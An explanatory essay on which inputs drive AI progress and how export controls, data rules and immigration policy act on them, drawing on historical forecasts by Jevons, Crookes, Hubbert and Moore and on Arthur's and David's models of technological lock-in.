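# Technological path dependence and the limits of forecasting what drives AI

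## Drivers, policies and deep uncertainty

Governments that want to speed up, slow down or steer a technology usually act on its inputs. They fund research, restrict exports, or change the rules on who may use which data. The United States, for example, bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. It added rules on remote access in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026), because Chinese companies can rent computing power built on American chips from data centres in other countries. Whether any of this slows Chinese AI depends on how well officials enforce it and on whether chips account for a good part of what makes AI systems better. That may be true in one year and much less true five years later, while the policy stays on the books.

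A *key driver* is an input or method that accounts for a large share of a technology's progress in a given period. A *policy lever* is something a government or company can act on, such as chip sales, to influence a driver. Governments and companies may have no lever for an important driver. For example, they cannot put export controls on an idea in a published paper. They may also have a lever that works, but only on a driver that no longer contributes much to progress.

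### Three inputs and their levers

Most current AI rests on machine learning, in which a system learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Ben Buchanan, writing in 2020 for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the method: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, a text-generating model from OpenAI. The data was about 540 gigabytes of human writing, which the engineers filtered from almost a trillion words. The algorithm had about 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its task was to predict the next word. High-performance computers then ran for days to adjust the parameters to useful values. Computing power, or *compute*, is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

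Learning to predict text in this way is *pre-training*, the first and broadest stage in making a language model. *Training compute* is the compute a developer uses to make a model, and *inference compute* is the compute used each time somebody runs the finished model. The distinction matters more now because developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer, and generating all that text uses inference compute. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes returns to scale in both training and inference. During training, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the model, its dataset and its compute grow. In reasoning models, more inference compute has also brought new abilities. "Compute drives progress" can therefore be true of either kind of compute, and a rule written with only one in mind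 may miss the other.

Policy affects access to data mainly through privacy and data-sharing rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI, Encryption, and Data Flows* (2025) describes this access as highly sensitive to changes in the law, and the European Union is considering such a change. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The text would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already rely on that ground, but its legality is disputed, and the new article would settle the dispute in their favour. The Council also kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The amendment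 is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not fix its own position until February 2027.

People develop algorithms, so governments can influence algorithmic progress through research funding and immigration policy. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap for the H-1B, a visa for skilled foreign workers. A month after that proposal, the administration renewed a separate $100,000 entry fee that had run into trouble in court, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026). The department says its own fee is meant to recover part of the cost of running the immigration system, so policies that affect AI research can evidently change for reasons that have little to do with AI.

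Governments influence access to compute mainly by controlling chips. Associated Press reports that the American rules of November 2026 require overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users, and impose additional licensing on chip sales to five further countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because chips are physical goods from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost. As late as 2020, CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* described compute as the input that policy discussions neglected.

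How easily policymakers can control a driver, though, doesn't show how much it contributes. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* warned that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were", partly because a shortage of talent probably constrained most AI researchers more than a shortage of compute did. That is a fair point about most researchers, but it applies less to the few developers who train the largest models, and chip controls mainly concern those developers.

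### Path dependence and lock-in

Which driver comes to dominate, and for how long, depends partly on history. *Path dependence* means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, including small ones. The economic historian Paul David (2000) makes the idea precise in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, using a process that moves at random between several states. If one state is a trap that the process can never leave, and the process can reach it from every other state, it will eventually end up there, and its history affects only the route. If there is a second trap, the process stays in whichever one it reaches first, so an early accident can fix the outcome for good. This second process is path dependent because its history affects where it ends up in the long run.

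*Lock-in* is a state in which the current technology or rule has become very hard to leave. David pictures it as the region around one of the traps, from which a system escapes only if some outside force changes the system itself. In the 1980s, the economist Brian Arthur developed the formal model of how markets get into such a state. Lock-in need not be a mistake, since a system can lock in to the best available option, or to one that is just as good as the others. It can also end. In David's example, American telecommunications regulation had become locked in through a path-dependent process of its own. Microwave transmission arrived in the 1950s and removed the conditions that had kept the regulation in place, which eventually led to the break-up of the telephone company AT&T and a more liberal set of rules.

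### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire does not know which will burn, but can estimate how many from past records. This is a case of *risk*, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, at least approximately. Such records rarely exist for outside shocks to a locked-in technology. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Any one of these three is enough.

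AI policy involves uncertainty about causal models, probabilities and values. Researchers disagree about how data, algorithms and compute combine to produce a better system. Nobody has a good basis for estimating the probability that a new training method will make today's scarce input plentiful or irrelevant. People who agreed on both of those could still differ on whether slowing a rival is worth the harm to allies and trade. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat deep uncertainty as the normal condition for anyone who regulates AI.

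A forecaster can always treat deep uncertainty as risk by assigning a probability. But where experts' models differ, that probability mostly reflects which model the forecaster picked, and a second forecaster with equal knowledge may give a quite different one.

### Forecasting progress and forecasting its driver

Predicting how capable AI systems will be at some date is a different task from predicting which inputs will drive that progress, and a forecaster can do well at either one and badly at the other. Extending a trend line may be enough to predict capability, even for someone with no opinion about what is causing the trend.

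*The AI innovation race*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a survey of more than 400 AI researchers that CSET published in 2023. The researchers chose the most important contributor to AI progress from five candidates: data, compute, algorithms, the number of researchers, and the level of support for AI projects. 59% chose compute for the previous ten years, but only 40% chose it for the next ten, with more choosing algorithms. CSET warned that researchers may overestimate the importance of researchers. Respondents were predicting what would drive AI progress, not how fast it would be, so someone who expected very rapid progress could have given the same answer as someone who expected a standstill.

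### A policy that loses effect under a correct forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country's AI improves by 100 points a year on some agreed scale, and forecasters correctly expect it to keep doing so if left alone. At first, compute supplies 60 points, and data and algorithms supply the other 40. A foreign government then imposes a chip control that halves compute's contribution. Some years later, compute supplies only 30 points and the other inputs supply 70. The control still halves compute's contribution.

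| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress without the control | 100 | 100 |
| Part supplied by compute | 60 | 30 |
| Part removed by the control | 30 | 15 |
| Yearly progress under the control | 70 | 85 |

The control first reduced progress by 30% and later by only 15%, even though the forecast of total progress was right throughout. In general, the reduction is *s* × *c*, where *s* is compute's share of progress and *c* is the fraction of compute's contribution that the control removes. A forecast of total progress does not determine either number. To get back to a 30% reduction in the later period, the government would have to raise *c* from one half to one, which means removing compute's contribution entirely. If compute's share fell below 30%, no control on compute could reduce progress by 30%.

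Officials who watch only the other country's results may also misdiagnose why the controls are failing, because smuggling and an outdated view of what drives AI can have the same effect on total progress. If they see its yearly progress rise from 70 to 85, they may well conclude that smuggling has got worse. With real chip controls, they could be right. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, does criticise smuggling and leaky enforcement, but it mainly argues that the controls rest on a hardware-centred view of AI that no longer fits the technology. Better enforcement would help with smuggling but would not correct that view.

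### What the example leaves out

The example treats compute's share as a known number. For real AI systems it is an estimate, and a loose one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a single capability scale and then estimates the effects of compute and of algorithms separately. In simplified form the relation is

capability = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much capability a given proportional increase in compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. For LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, *k* comes out at 0.18 and *b* rises by 0.30 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability then falls each year by a factor of e^(0.30/0.18), or about five, with a 95% confidence interval from two to ten.

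A rough calculation shows how uncertain compute's share of progress is. Kolt and colleagues estimate that training compute grew by an average of four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. Growth of 4.5 times adds 0.18 × ln(4.5), or about 0.27, to capability each year, against 0.30 from algorithms, so compute would supply about 47% of progress. But the confidence interval for the yearly rise in *b* runs from 0.12 to 0.48, which puts compute's share anywhere from 69% down to 36%. That difference is most of the gap between the two periods in the invented example. The growth figure also covers AI models in general, not just LLaMA, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

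The relation above also assumes that the shares add up, which implies that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in one ten thousand times larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that there was too little data to test this, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. According to its analysis, many of the gains credited to new algorithms depend on scale, and may result more from growing compute than from a stream of new ideas. The measured rate of progress can even range from zero to seemingly unbounded, depending on which older algorithm is used as the baseline.

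This could matter a good deal for the chip control. Suppose that 20 of the 70 points from other inputs in the later period come from techniques that help only in very large training runs, and that the control halves those points too. The loss is then 25 points instead of 15, and the policy keeps most of its effect. Substitution could instead reduce the loss, because a laboratory short of chips can assign its best people to saving compute and may recover some of the 15 points.

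Because of substitution, a policy can itself change which driver matters. In the example, compute's share fell from 60 to 30 for reasons unrelated to the control. Chatham House argues that real laboratories adapt around limits on hardware, and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It attributes this to better memory management and the use of synthetic data, which is training data generated by other AI models. It also accepts that export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies. Nobody can observe whether DeepSeek would have found the same savings without the controls, and even a laboratory with plenty of chips benefits from cheaper training. The case is therefore only suggestive evidence that the controls led to the savings.

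Kolt and colleagues describe how algorithms that predict house prices also influence them, because buyers and sellers act on the predictions and the resulting prices feed into the next round of predictions. A forecast that chips will decide the future of AI can instead undermine itself, because governments that act on it raise the reward for doing without chips. If compute's share then falls, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong from the start or became wrong because governments acted on it.

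## Coal, nitrate and oil as expected drivers, 1865 to the 2010s

Forecasts of this kind are easier to judge for older technologies, because enough time has passed to see what replaced the expected driver. Three famous ones each concern a raw material that seemed irreplaceable: coal for British industry, nitrate for wheat, and oil from American wells.

### Jevons and British coal

In the 1860s Britain burned more coal than all other countries combined. William Stanley Jevons, a young economist in Manchester, asked in *The Coal Question* (1865) how long that could last. He used official mining returns, which began only in 1854, and found that output was growing by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, annual consumption would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607.5 million in 1961, and Britain would burn a total of about 100 billion tons by 1970. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that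 the country had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface. The deepest mine then went down about 2,500 feet.

Jevons concluded that growth in Britain's coal use had to slow, because deeper mines would make coal expensive long before the seams were empty, and that the slowdown would become noticeable within a century. He did not expect the country ever to burn 2,607.5 million tons in a year. A better estimate of the reserves would hardly have mattered, since at 3.5% growth 83 billion tons last about 103 years, and 50% more coal adds only 11 or 12 years.

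He also considered two solutions. The first was to use coal more efficiently, but he thought this would increase consumption, an effect economists still call the Jevons paradox. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total coal consumption had then risen tenfold because so many more people bought iron once it was cheaper. The second was to replace coal with another source of power. Wind was too irregular, good sites for water power were scarce, and electricity had to be generated from some other source. Jevons conceded that petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but it cost about £15 a ton, when the best coal cost nine shillings on board ship at Newcastle, and he believed the supply was far more limited.

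Jevons rejected taxes and export duties on coal, and proposed that Britain pay off its national debt while it was still rich. His publisher sent the book to William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. According to *Frightening the ‘Landed Fogies’* (1991), Gladstone replied that it had strengthened his conviction that the debt should come down. In his 1866 budget speech, recorded in Hansard as *The Financial Statement*, Gladstone used the coal projection to argue for repayment while opposing any legal limit on coal use. He did not think the case required certainty about the decline: "That it may happen within reasonable bounds of expectation is enough."

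FRED's historical series *Coal Production for United Kingdom* shows that actual output stayed close to the projection for a decade and then fell further and further below it.

| Year | Projection at 3.5% growth (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 |

The economist A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition of Jevons's *The Coal Question*, complained that two royal commissions had read his projection as a prophecy and then discredited it for failing. Growth did slow, as Jevons had predicted, but Flux gave reason to doubt Jevons's view that deeper mines would be the cause. Coal output had slowed in neighbouring countries at about the same time, and Flux thought the spread of the steam engine had produced a burst of growth that could not last once steam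 was the general source of power.

British coal output peaked in 1913. Coal still supplied around 90% of the country's energy in 1950, but only about half in 1970 and less than 3% by 2023, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). Oil replaced much of the coal at first, followed by natural gas and, to a lesser extent, nuclear power and renewables. The UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) puts 2025 production at 120,000 tonnes, less than a two-thousandth of the peak. Exhaustion did not cause the decline. Even if Britain had mined at the 1913 rate every year since 1861, it would have extracted less than 50 billion tons, so if Hull's estimate was roughly right, a large part of the coal is still underground.

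Jevons correctly predicted that growth would slow within a century and that other countries would overtake Britain, as the United States had done by 1899. But he wrongly expected that nothing better would ever replace coal. Britain now uses almost none and is far richer than in 1865. His advice on the debt did not depend on that mistake, since a smaller debt would have helped later generations whatever fuel they used. The advice had little lasting effect, and Flux notes in his preface that by 1906 the debt was back near its 1865 level.

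### Crookes, nitrate and wheat

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, a scientific society, the chemist William Crookes warned of a wheat shortage, which he calculated would be serious by 1931. About 516.5 million people lived on wheat bread, up from about 370 million in 1870, and growth at the same rate would have brought the number to roughly 765 million by 1931. The Spectator reported that he had dismissed larger harvests in Britain, the United States, Russia, Canada and Australia as insufficient. It also compared him with Jevons, who was by then supposed to have predicted "a great world coal-famine".

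If farmers could not find enough new land, they had to grow more wheat on each acre, which required nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can absorb it only after it has combined with other elements, a change chemists call fixation. Farmers could add fixed nitrogen in manure or in sodium nitrate, which came mainly from deposits in the Chilean desert. Those deposits were finite, so Crookes warned of a shortage and, in the same speech, asked chemists to try to prevent it by fixing nitrogen from the air. A contemporary review of *The Wheat Problem*, his book based on the speech, described this as his proposed remedy.

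Chemists found ways to fix nitrogen from the air well before 1931. By 1905 a Norwegian factory was doing it with electric arcs, using cheap hydroelectric power. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a more economical method, in which nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia under high pressure over a catalyst. Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process at the chemical company BASF, which opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau in 1913. Synthetic nitrogen then took most of the market from Chilean nitrate, and world harvests now depend heavily on it.

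Crookes chose the right problem and the right remedy, but his date of 1931 is harder to defend. Wheat farmers were struggling with a glut that year, and synthetic fertiliser was probably not the main reason. Farmers in Canada, Argentina and Australia had ploughed much new land, and most of them used little nitrogen fertiliser on it. Without the Haber-Bosch process, the shortage might have come later in the century, but probably not by 1931.

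### Warnings that defeat themselves

A forecast of the form "this will happen unless somebody acts" is hard to score. If people act and the harm does not occur, nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the warning was correct and useful or a false alarm.

Suppose one forecaster issues ten warnings that would all come true if nobody acted, and people prevent seven of the harms. A second forecaster also issues ten warnings, seven of which would not come true even if nobody acted. Both score three out of ten, although the first was right every time and the second was mostly wrong. Excusing every warning that led to action would not solve this, because almost any warning leads somebody to act, so almost none could count as false.

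A better test is to check the parts of the argument that the response could not have affected. One is Crookes's claim that new land would not be enough. It failed for the period up to 1931, mostly because of land where farmers were not using the new fertiliser. His claim that larger harvests would eventually need nitrogen from the air has held up well.

Crookes's address made nitrogen fixation a prominent problem, but German chemists and companies had strong reasons to work on it whatever they thought about wheat, because nitrates were also an ingredient of explosives and Germany imported large amounts from Chile. The address may have brought the solution forward by some years, or hardly at all.

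### Hubbert and American oil

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956 that US oil production would soon peak. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he reasoned that production of a finite resource begins at zero and must end at zero, and that the area under the production curve is the total amount producers ever extract. Given an approximate total and the production so far, few smooth curves fit. The peak came in about 1965 with a total of 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 with 200 billion. As with Jevons's coal, a much larger stock delayed the peak by only a few years.

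In the mathematical form that Hubbert later gave the curve, yearly production is

*P* = *k* × *Q* × (1 − *Q*/*U*)

where *Q* is the oil produced so far, *U* is the total that producers will ever extract and *k* is the initial growth rate. Production is highest when half the oil is gone, and at that point it equals *kU*/4. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* gives the forecast as a peak of around 3 billion barrels a year out of a total of about 200 billion, which corresponds to a *k* of 6% a year. Everything depends on *U* staying fixed. Hubbert's forecast held for the technology of the time and for the total that geologists then expected, as AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert’s Curve Piqued Interest* points out.

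Hubbert argued that the coming decline in oil production made nuclear energy essential, according to MarineLink, a shipping news site. This recommendation was riskier than Jevons's because it depended on one replacement. Reactors mainly produce electricity, whereas most oil goes into vehicles, so even a large nuclear programme would have replaced only part of the lost oil. The government did not act on the forecast at first. Hubbert repeated it in a National Academy of Sciences report commissioned by President Kennedy, but the report was ignored, according to EBSCO's *M. King Hubbert*. Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, who expected far more oil, disputed Hubbert's figures for years.

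US oil production peaked in 1970, at about 3.5 billion barrels, and then declined for 38 years. Deming recounts in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that it began to rise again in 2009 and passed the old peak in 2018. The new oil came largely from shale and similar rock, which holds oil too tightly for an ordinary well. Drillers learned to turn the well sideways to follow the rock layer, then crack the rock with high-pressure fluid. The oil was there in 1956, but an estimate of what producers could extract with that year's methods would rightly have excluded nearly all of it.

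Deming regards Hubbert's theory as effectively falsified and flawed from the start, because Hubbert had conceded that production need not follow a single curve. This is a serious objection to treating the curve as a law, since if a second curve can begin at any time, the first cannot show that a decline is permanent. The forecast's practical value, though, depends largely on the planning horizon. Anyone who used it in 1956 to plan for the next thirty years would have done very well, and better than someone who relied on McKelvey, but it would have badly misled anyone planning for sixty years.

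### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

Jevons, Crookes and Hubbert are famous partly because their forecasts were so striking, and striking forecasts are a poor guide to how well forecasting usually works. A fairer test is to score every forecast on a list, including the dull ones.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly at best, and expertise in the specific field did not improve it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. People were also significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself. This is discouraging for policy, since governments usually care about the effects.

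The best-known list is by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, who in 1967 named one hundred innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all of them. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely, meaning that the innovation had arrived before 2001. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker, later reviewed the exercise and found the method reasonable.

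Albright divided the list of forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to a sustained underlying trend in computing. Falling costs made it cheaper to innovate, which allowed more people to learn and contribute, and their work lowered costs again.

The economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that projecting the historical pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Some of the missing innovations, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible but unpopular.

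Kay's point also suggests a reason to discount the 80%. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 counts as correct whether it arrives in 1999 or in 1975. In a field that moves faster than expected, a forecaster can therefore badly underestimate the pace and still get nearly every item right. Overestimating the pace of a slow field by as much counts as a miss. Some of the gap between computing and the other fields may come from how the list was worded and scored.

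Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check even precise ones could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, and "very likely" might mean 70% or 95%. A success rate under 50% would be a much worse result if it meant 95%. There was usually no simple baseline, so nobody could say whether the forecasts had been easy or hard. It was often unclear whether forecasters had any incentive to be accurate, and very few studies could show what made some of them more accurate than others.

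These problems limit both the pessimistic and the optimistic conclusions. *The track record of futurists seems … fine* (2022), a later review by Holden Karnofsky listed in the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, relies on scored predictions from a small sample of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The evidence supports low confidence in any single long-range technology forecast, but not a precise success rate that could be applied to new forecasts.

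### Moore's law and the techniques behind it

The trend that Albright's explanation fits best began as a line through five data points. Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components on the most economical chip from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The number was doubling every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) extended the line to 65,000 components by 1975. He saw no reason the rate would not hold for at least ten years, but was less certain about later years.

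The industry doubled the number of components on a chip nine times in those ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so chips had about half the predicted number, a small error for a thousandfold extrapolation. In 1975 Moore revised the expected rate to a doubling about every two years, and chips kept roughly to that pace into the 2010s.

The sources of improvement in chips changed over time. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reviewed a period in which annual doubling implied a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. Manufacturers had narrowed the lines on a chip from about 25 micrometres to 5. If the spaces between lines shrank equally, 25 times as many components (5 × 5) could fit in the same area. The remaining factor of about 2,600 had to come from larger chips and cleverer packing of components.

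Engineers later replaced much of the technology. In the 1980s the industry moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power when it is not switching. Copper wiring began to replace aluminium in the late 1990s, and from 2011 manufacturers replaced flat transistors with ones that had upright fins. To print finer patterns, they moved from mercury lamps to ultraviolet lasers and then to extreme ultraviolet light. A 1975 forecast that any one existing technique would sustain the industry until 2015 would have failed, although the forecast of the total did well.

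The number of components on a chip kept growing as Moore's law predicted, but some of the benefits ended. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also let chips run faster without using more power for their size. When that stopped, manufacturers used the extra components to put several processors on each chip, and programmers had to rewrite software to benefit. From then on, anyone using Moore's law to predict the speed of an ordinary program would have been wrong.

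Moore's law, like Hubbert's peak, is not a randomly chosen example, since people remember it because it lasted. Moore's projection also helped make itself true, and the abstract of a 2006 reprint of his 1965 article calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip makers and their suppliers planned new products and machines around the expected rate, and a company that fell behind could expect to lose customers. Crookes's warning had the opposite effect, since it gave chemists a reason to prevent what he predicted.

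## How economists explained lock-in, 1980 to 1995

Moore's projection came true partly because chip makers planned around it. Buyers can similarly settle on a technology if each chooses it because many others already have. Economists had long suspected that such a market would end up with one winner. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that the market would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but his theory could not be used to predict which firm that would be. In the 1980s, Brian Arthur addressed this problem by treating the growth of a market as a process subject to chance. Four leading journals rejected his paper over a period of six years before the *Economic Journal* published it, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

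### Arthur's model

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Neither side is better in itself, but each becomes safer as more drivers choose it. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Nobody can know beforehand which side will win, and a dog running into the road at the right moment might decide it.

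The model replaces the two sides of the road with two technologies, A and B. People keep an outdated machine until it wears out, then choose whichever technology offers them the higher payoff at that moment, and stay with it. Half are R-adopters, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-adopters, who naturally prefer B. Payoffs also depend on *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub>, the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology.

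| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | *a*<sub>R</sub> + *r* × *n*<sub>A</sub> | *b*<sub>R</sub> + *r* × *n*<sub>B</sub> |
| S-adopter | *a*<sub>S</sub> + *s* × *n*<sub>A</sub> | *b*<sub>S</sub> + *s* × *n*<sub>B</sub> |

The natural preferences mean that *a*<sub>R</sub> is larger than *b*<sub>R</sub>, and *b*<sub>S</sub> is larger than *a*<sub>S</sub>. If *r* and *s* are positive, there are *increasing returns*, which means each technology becomes more attractive with use, for instance because engineers learn from experience and build better versions. If *r* and *s* are negative, returns diminish, as with hydroelectric power, where developers use the best dam sites first.

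Arthur then imagines an observer who knows every number in the table but not the order in which people's old machines wear out. He calls the facts this observer cannot see "small events". To the observer, the next person to choose is equally likely to be R or S. A's lead, *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>, therefore follows a random walk, going up or down by one with each choice as if on the toss of a coin.

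Under increasing returns, the walk eventually stops being random. S-adopters choose A despite their natural preference once its lead exceeds (*b*<sub>S</sub> − *a*<sub>S</sub>)/*s*. From then on both types choose A, so the lead can only grow. Similarly, R-adopters switch to B if its lead exceeds (*a*<sub>R</sub> − *b*<sub>R</sub>)/*r*. These two thresholds are *absorbing barriers*, like the traps in Paul David's picture of lock-in. Under diminishing returns, the barriers reflect the walk. When one technology gets too far ahead, both types choose the other, and the market ends up split evenly.

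Arthur derives four properties of markets with increasing returns:

- The outcome can be inefficient, even if every individual choice was rational.
- It becomes inflexible, so a small tax or subsidy no longer changes what people choose.
- It is unpredictable, even for someone who knows supply and demand completely.
- Small events do not average out over time, and can decide which technology wins.

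### A worked example

Suppose R-adopters get 10 + *n*<sub>A</sub> from A and 8 + *n*<sub>B</sub> from B, while S-adopters get 8 + *n*<sub>A</sub> from A and 10 + *n*<sub>B</sub> from B. An S-adopter does better with A only if A leads by more than 2. At exactly 2 the payoffs tie, and in this example people then follow their natural preference. Once A leads by 3, the market is locked in to A, because the next person chooses A whatever their type and the lead grows to 4. B also needs a lead of 3, so by symmetry each technology wins half the time.

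To find how long this takes, let *E*(*d*) be the average number of further adopters before lock-in when one technology leads by *d*. Then

*E*(0) = 1 + *E*(1)

*E*(1) = 1 + ½*E*(0) + ½*E*(2)

*E*(2) = 1 + ½*E*(1)

The solution is *E*(0) = 9, *E*(1) = 8 and *E*(2) = 5, so lock-in takes nine adopters on average. A quarter of markets lock in after three adopters, and about 6% have still not locked in after 21. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a formal restatement, breaks ties at random, which would lower the average here to about 6.3.

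The first adopters strongly influence the outcome. If the first is an R, A's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if the second is also an R, it rises to 5/6. With constant returns, those two people would hardly affect A's share of a market of a thousand. Every run begins with the same empty market, so the differences between runs come entirely from what happens after the start. This is why Page separates path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

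Suppose a government pays half a point to everyone who chooses B. If it starts before anyone has adopted, R-adopters switch to B once it leads by 2 instead of 3, while S-adopters still switch to A only once it leads by 3. B's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. If the government waits until A leads by 3, the next S-adopter still gets half a point more from A, even with the subsidy, and chooses A. That gap widens by a point with each new adopter. Once A leads by 20, the subsidy must exceed 18 points to attract S-adopters and 22 to attract R-adopters. A subsidy above 22 makes everyone choose B, so a government that only wanted to keep both technologies in use would now be driving A out. Arthur describes this policy as a razor's edge.

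The more slowly returns increase, the longer it stays easy to change which technology wins. In a table that the economic historian Douglas Puffert adapted from Arthur's later article, the preferences are the same but payoffs rise by one point for every ten adopters. Lock-in then requires one technology to lead by 21 adopters, which happens after an average of 441 adoptions (21 × 21).

Neither outcome is worse in these examples. To show that a market can produce the worse outcome, Arthur used a different table in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In that table, all adopters are alike, and B starts out worse but improves faster.

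| Previous adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The first person chooses A because it gives 10 points and B gives 4. Each adoption makes A slightly better for the next person, so later adopters choose A too. After 50 adoptions, the next adopter gets 15 points from A, but would have gotten 19 from B if all the earlier adopters had chosen B.

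Chance plays no part in that second case, so the observer could predict the outcome perfectly. With two types of adopter, the observer can be certain that one technology will take the whole market but has only a 50% chance of naming which one.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that adopters cannot wait, that they look only at the current payoff, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Arthur also showed that if improvements run out, lock-in may not happen and both technologies can keep a share of the market.

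### The keyboard and the reactor

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gave the theory its most famous example. In David's account, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The bars hit the paper from below, so the typist did not notice a jam until she lifted the carriage and found a string of repeated letters. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington, the arms maker, completed the QWERTY layout in 1873.

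Very few people bought QWERTY typewriters at first, and there were probably no more than about 5,000 in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Engineers were already building machines that had no typebars to jam. Some of these came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. David identifies three conditions that then locked QWERTY in. First, a typist's training was useful only on a matching keyboard. Second, as more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, and as more typists learned it, offices had more reason to buy those machines. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, whereas manufacturers could now rearrange the keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Between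 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY.

David also concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that typists who switched to a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1932, recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

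In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) applied the theory to a far more expensive technology. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons. Cowan argued that other designs were probably better, and that light water won because of early and heavy investment. Much of that investment came from the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines. During the Cold War the American government was also in a hurry to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy, and its engineers knew light water best. The country's first full-scale civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor adapted from naval work. Each later plant added experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next plant.

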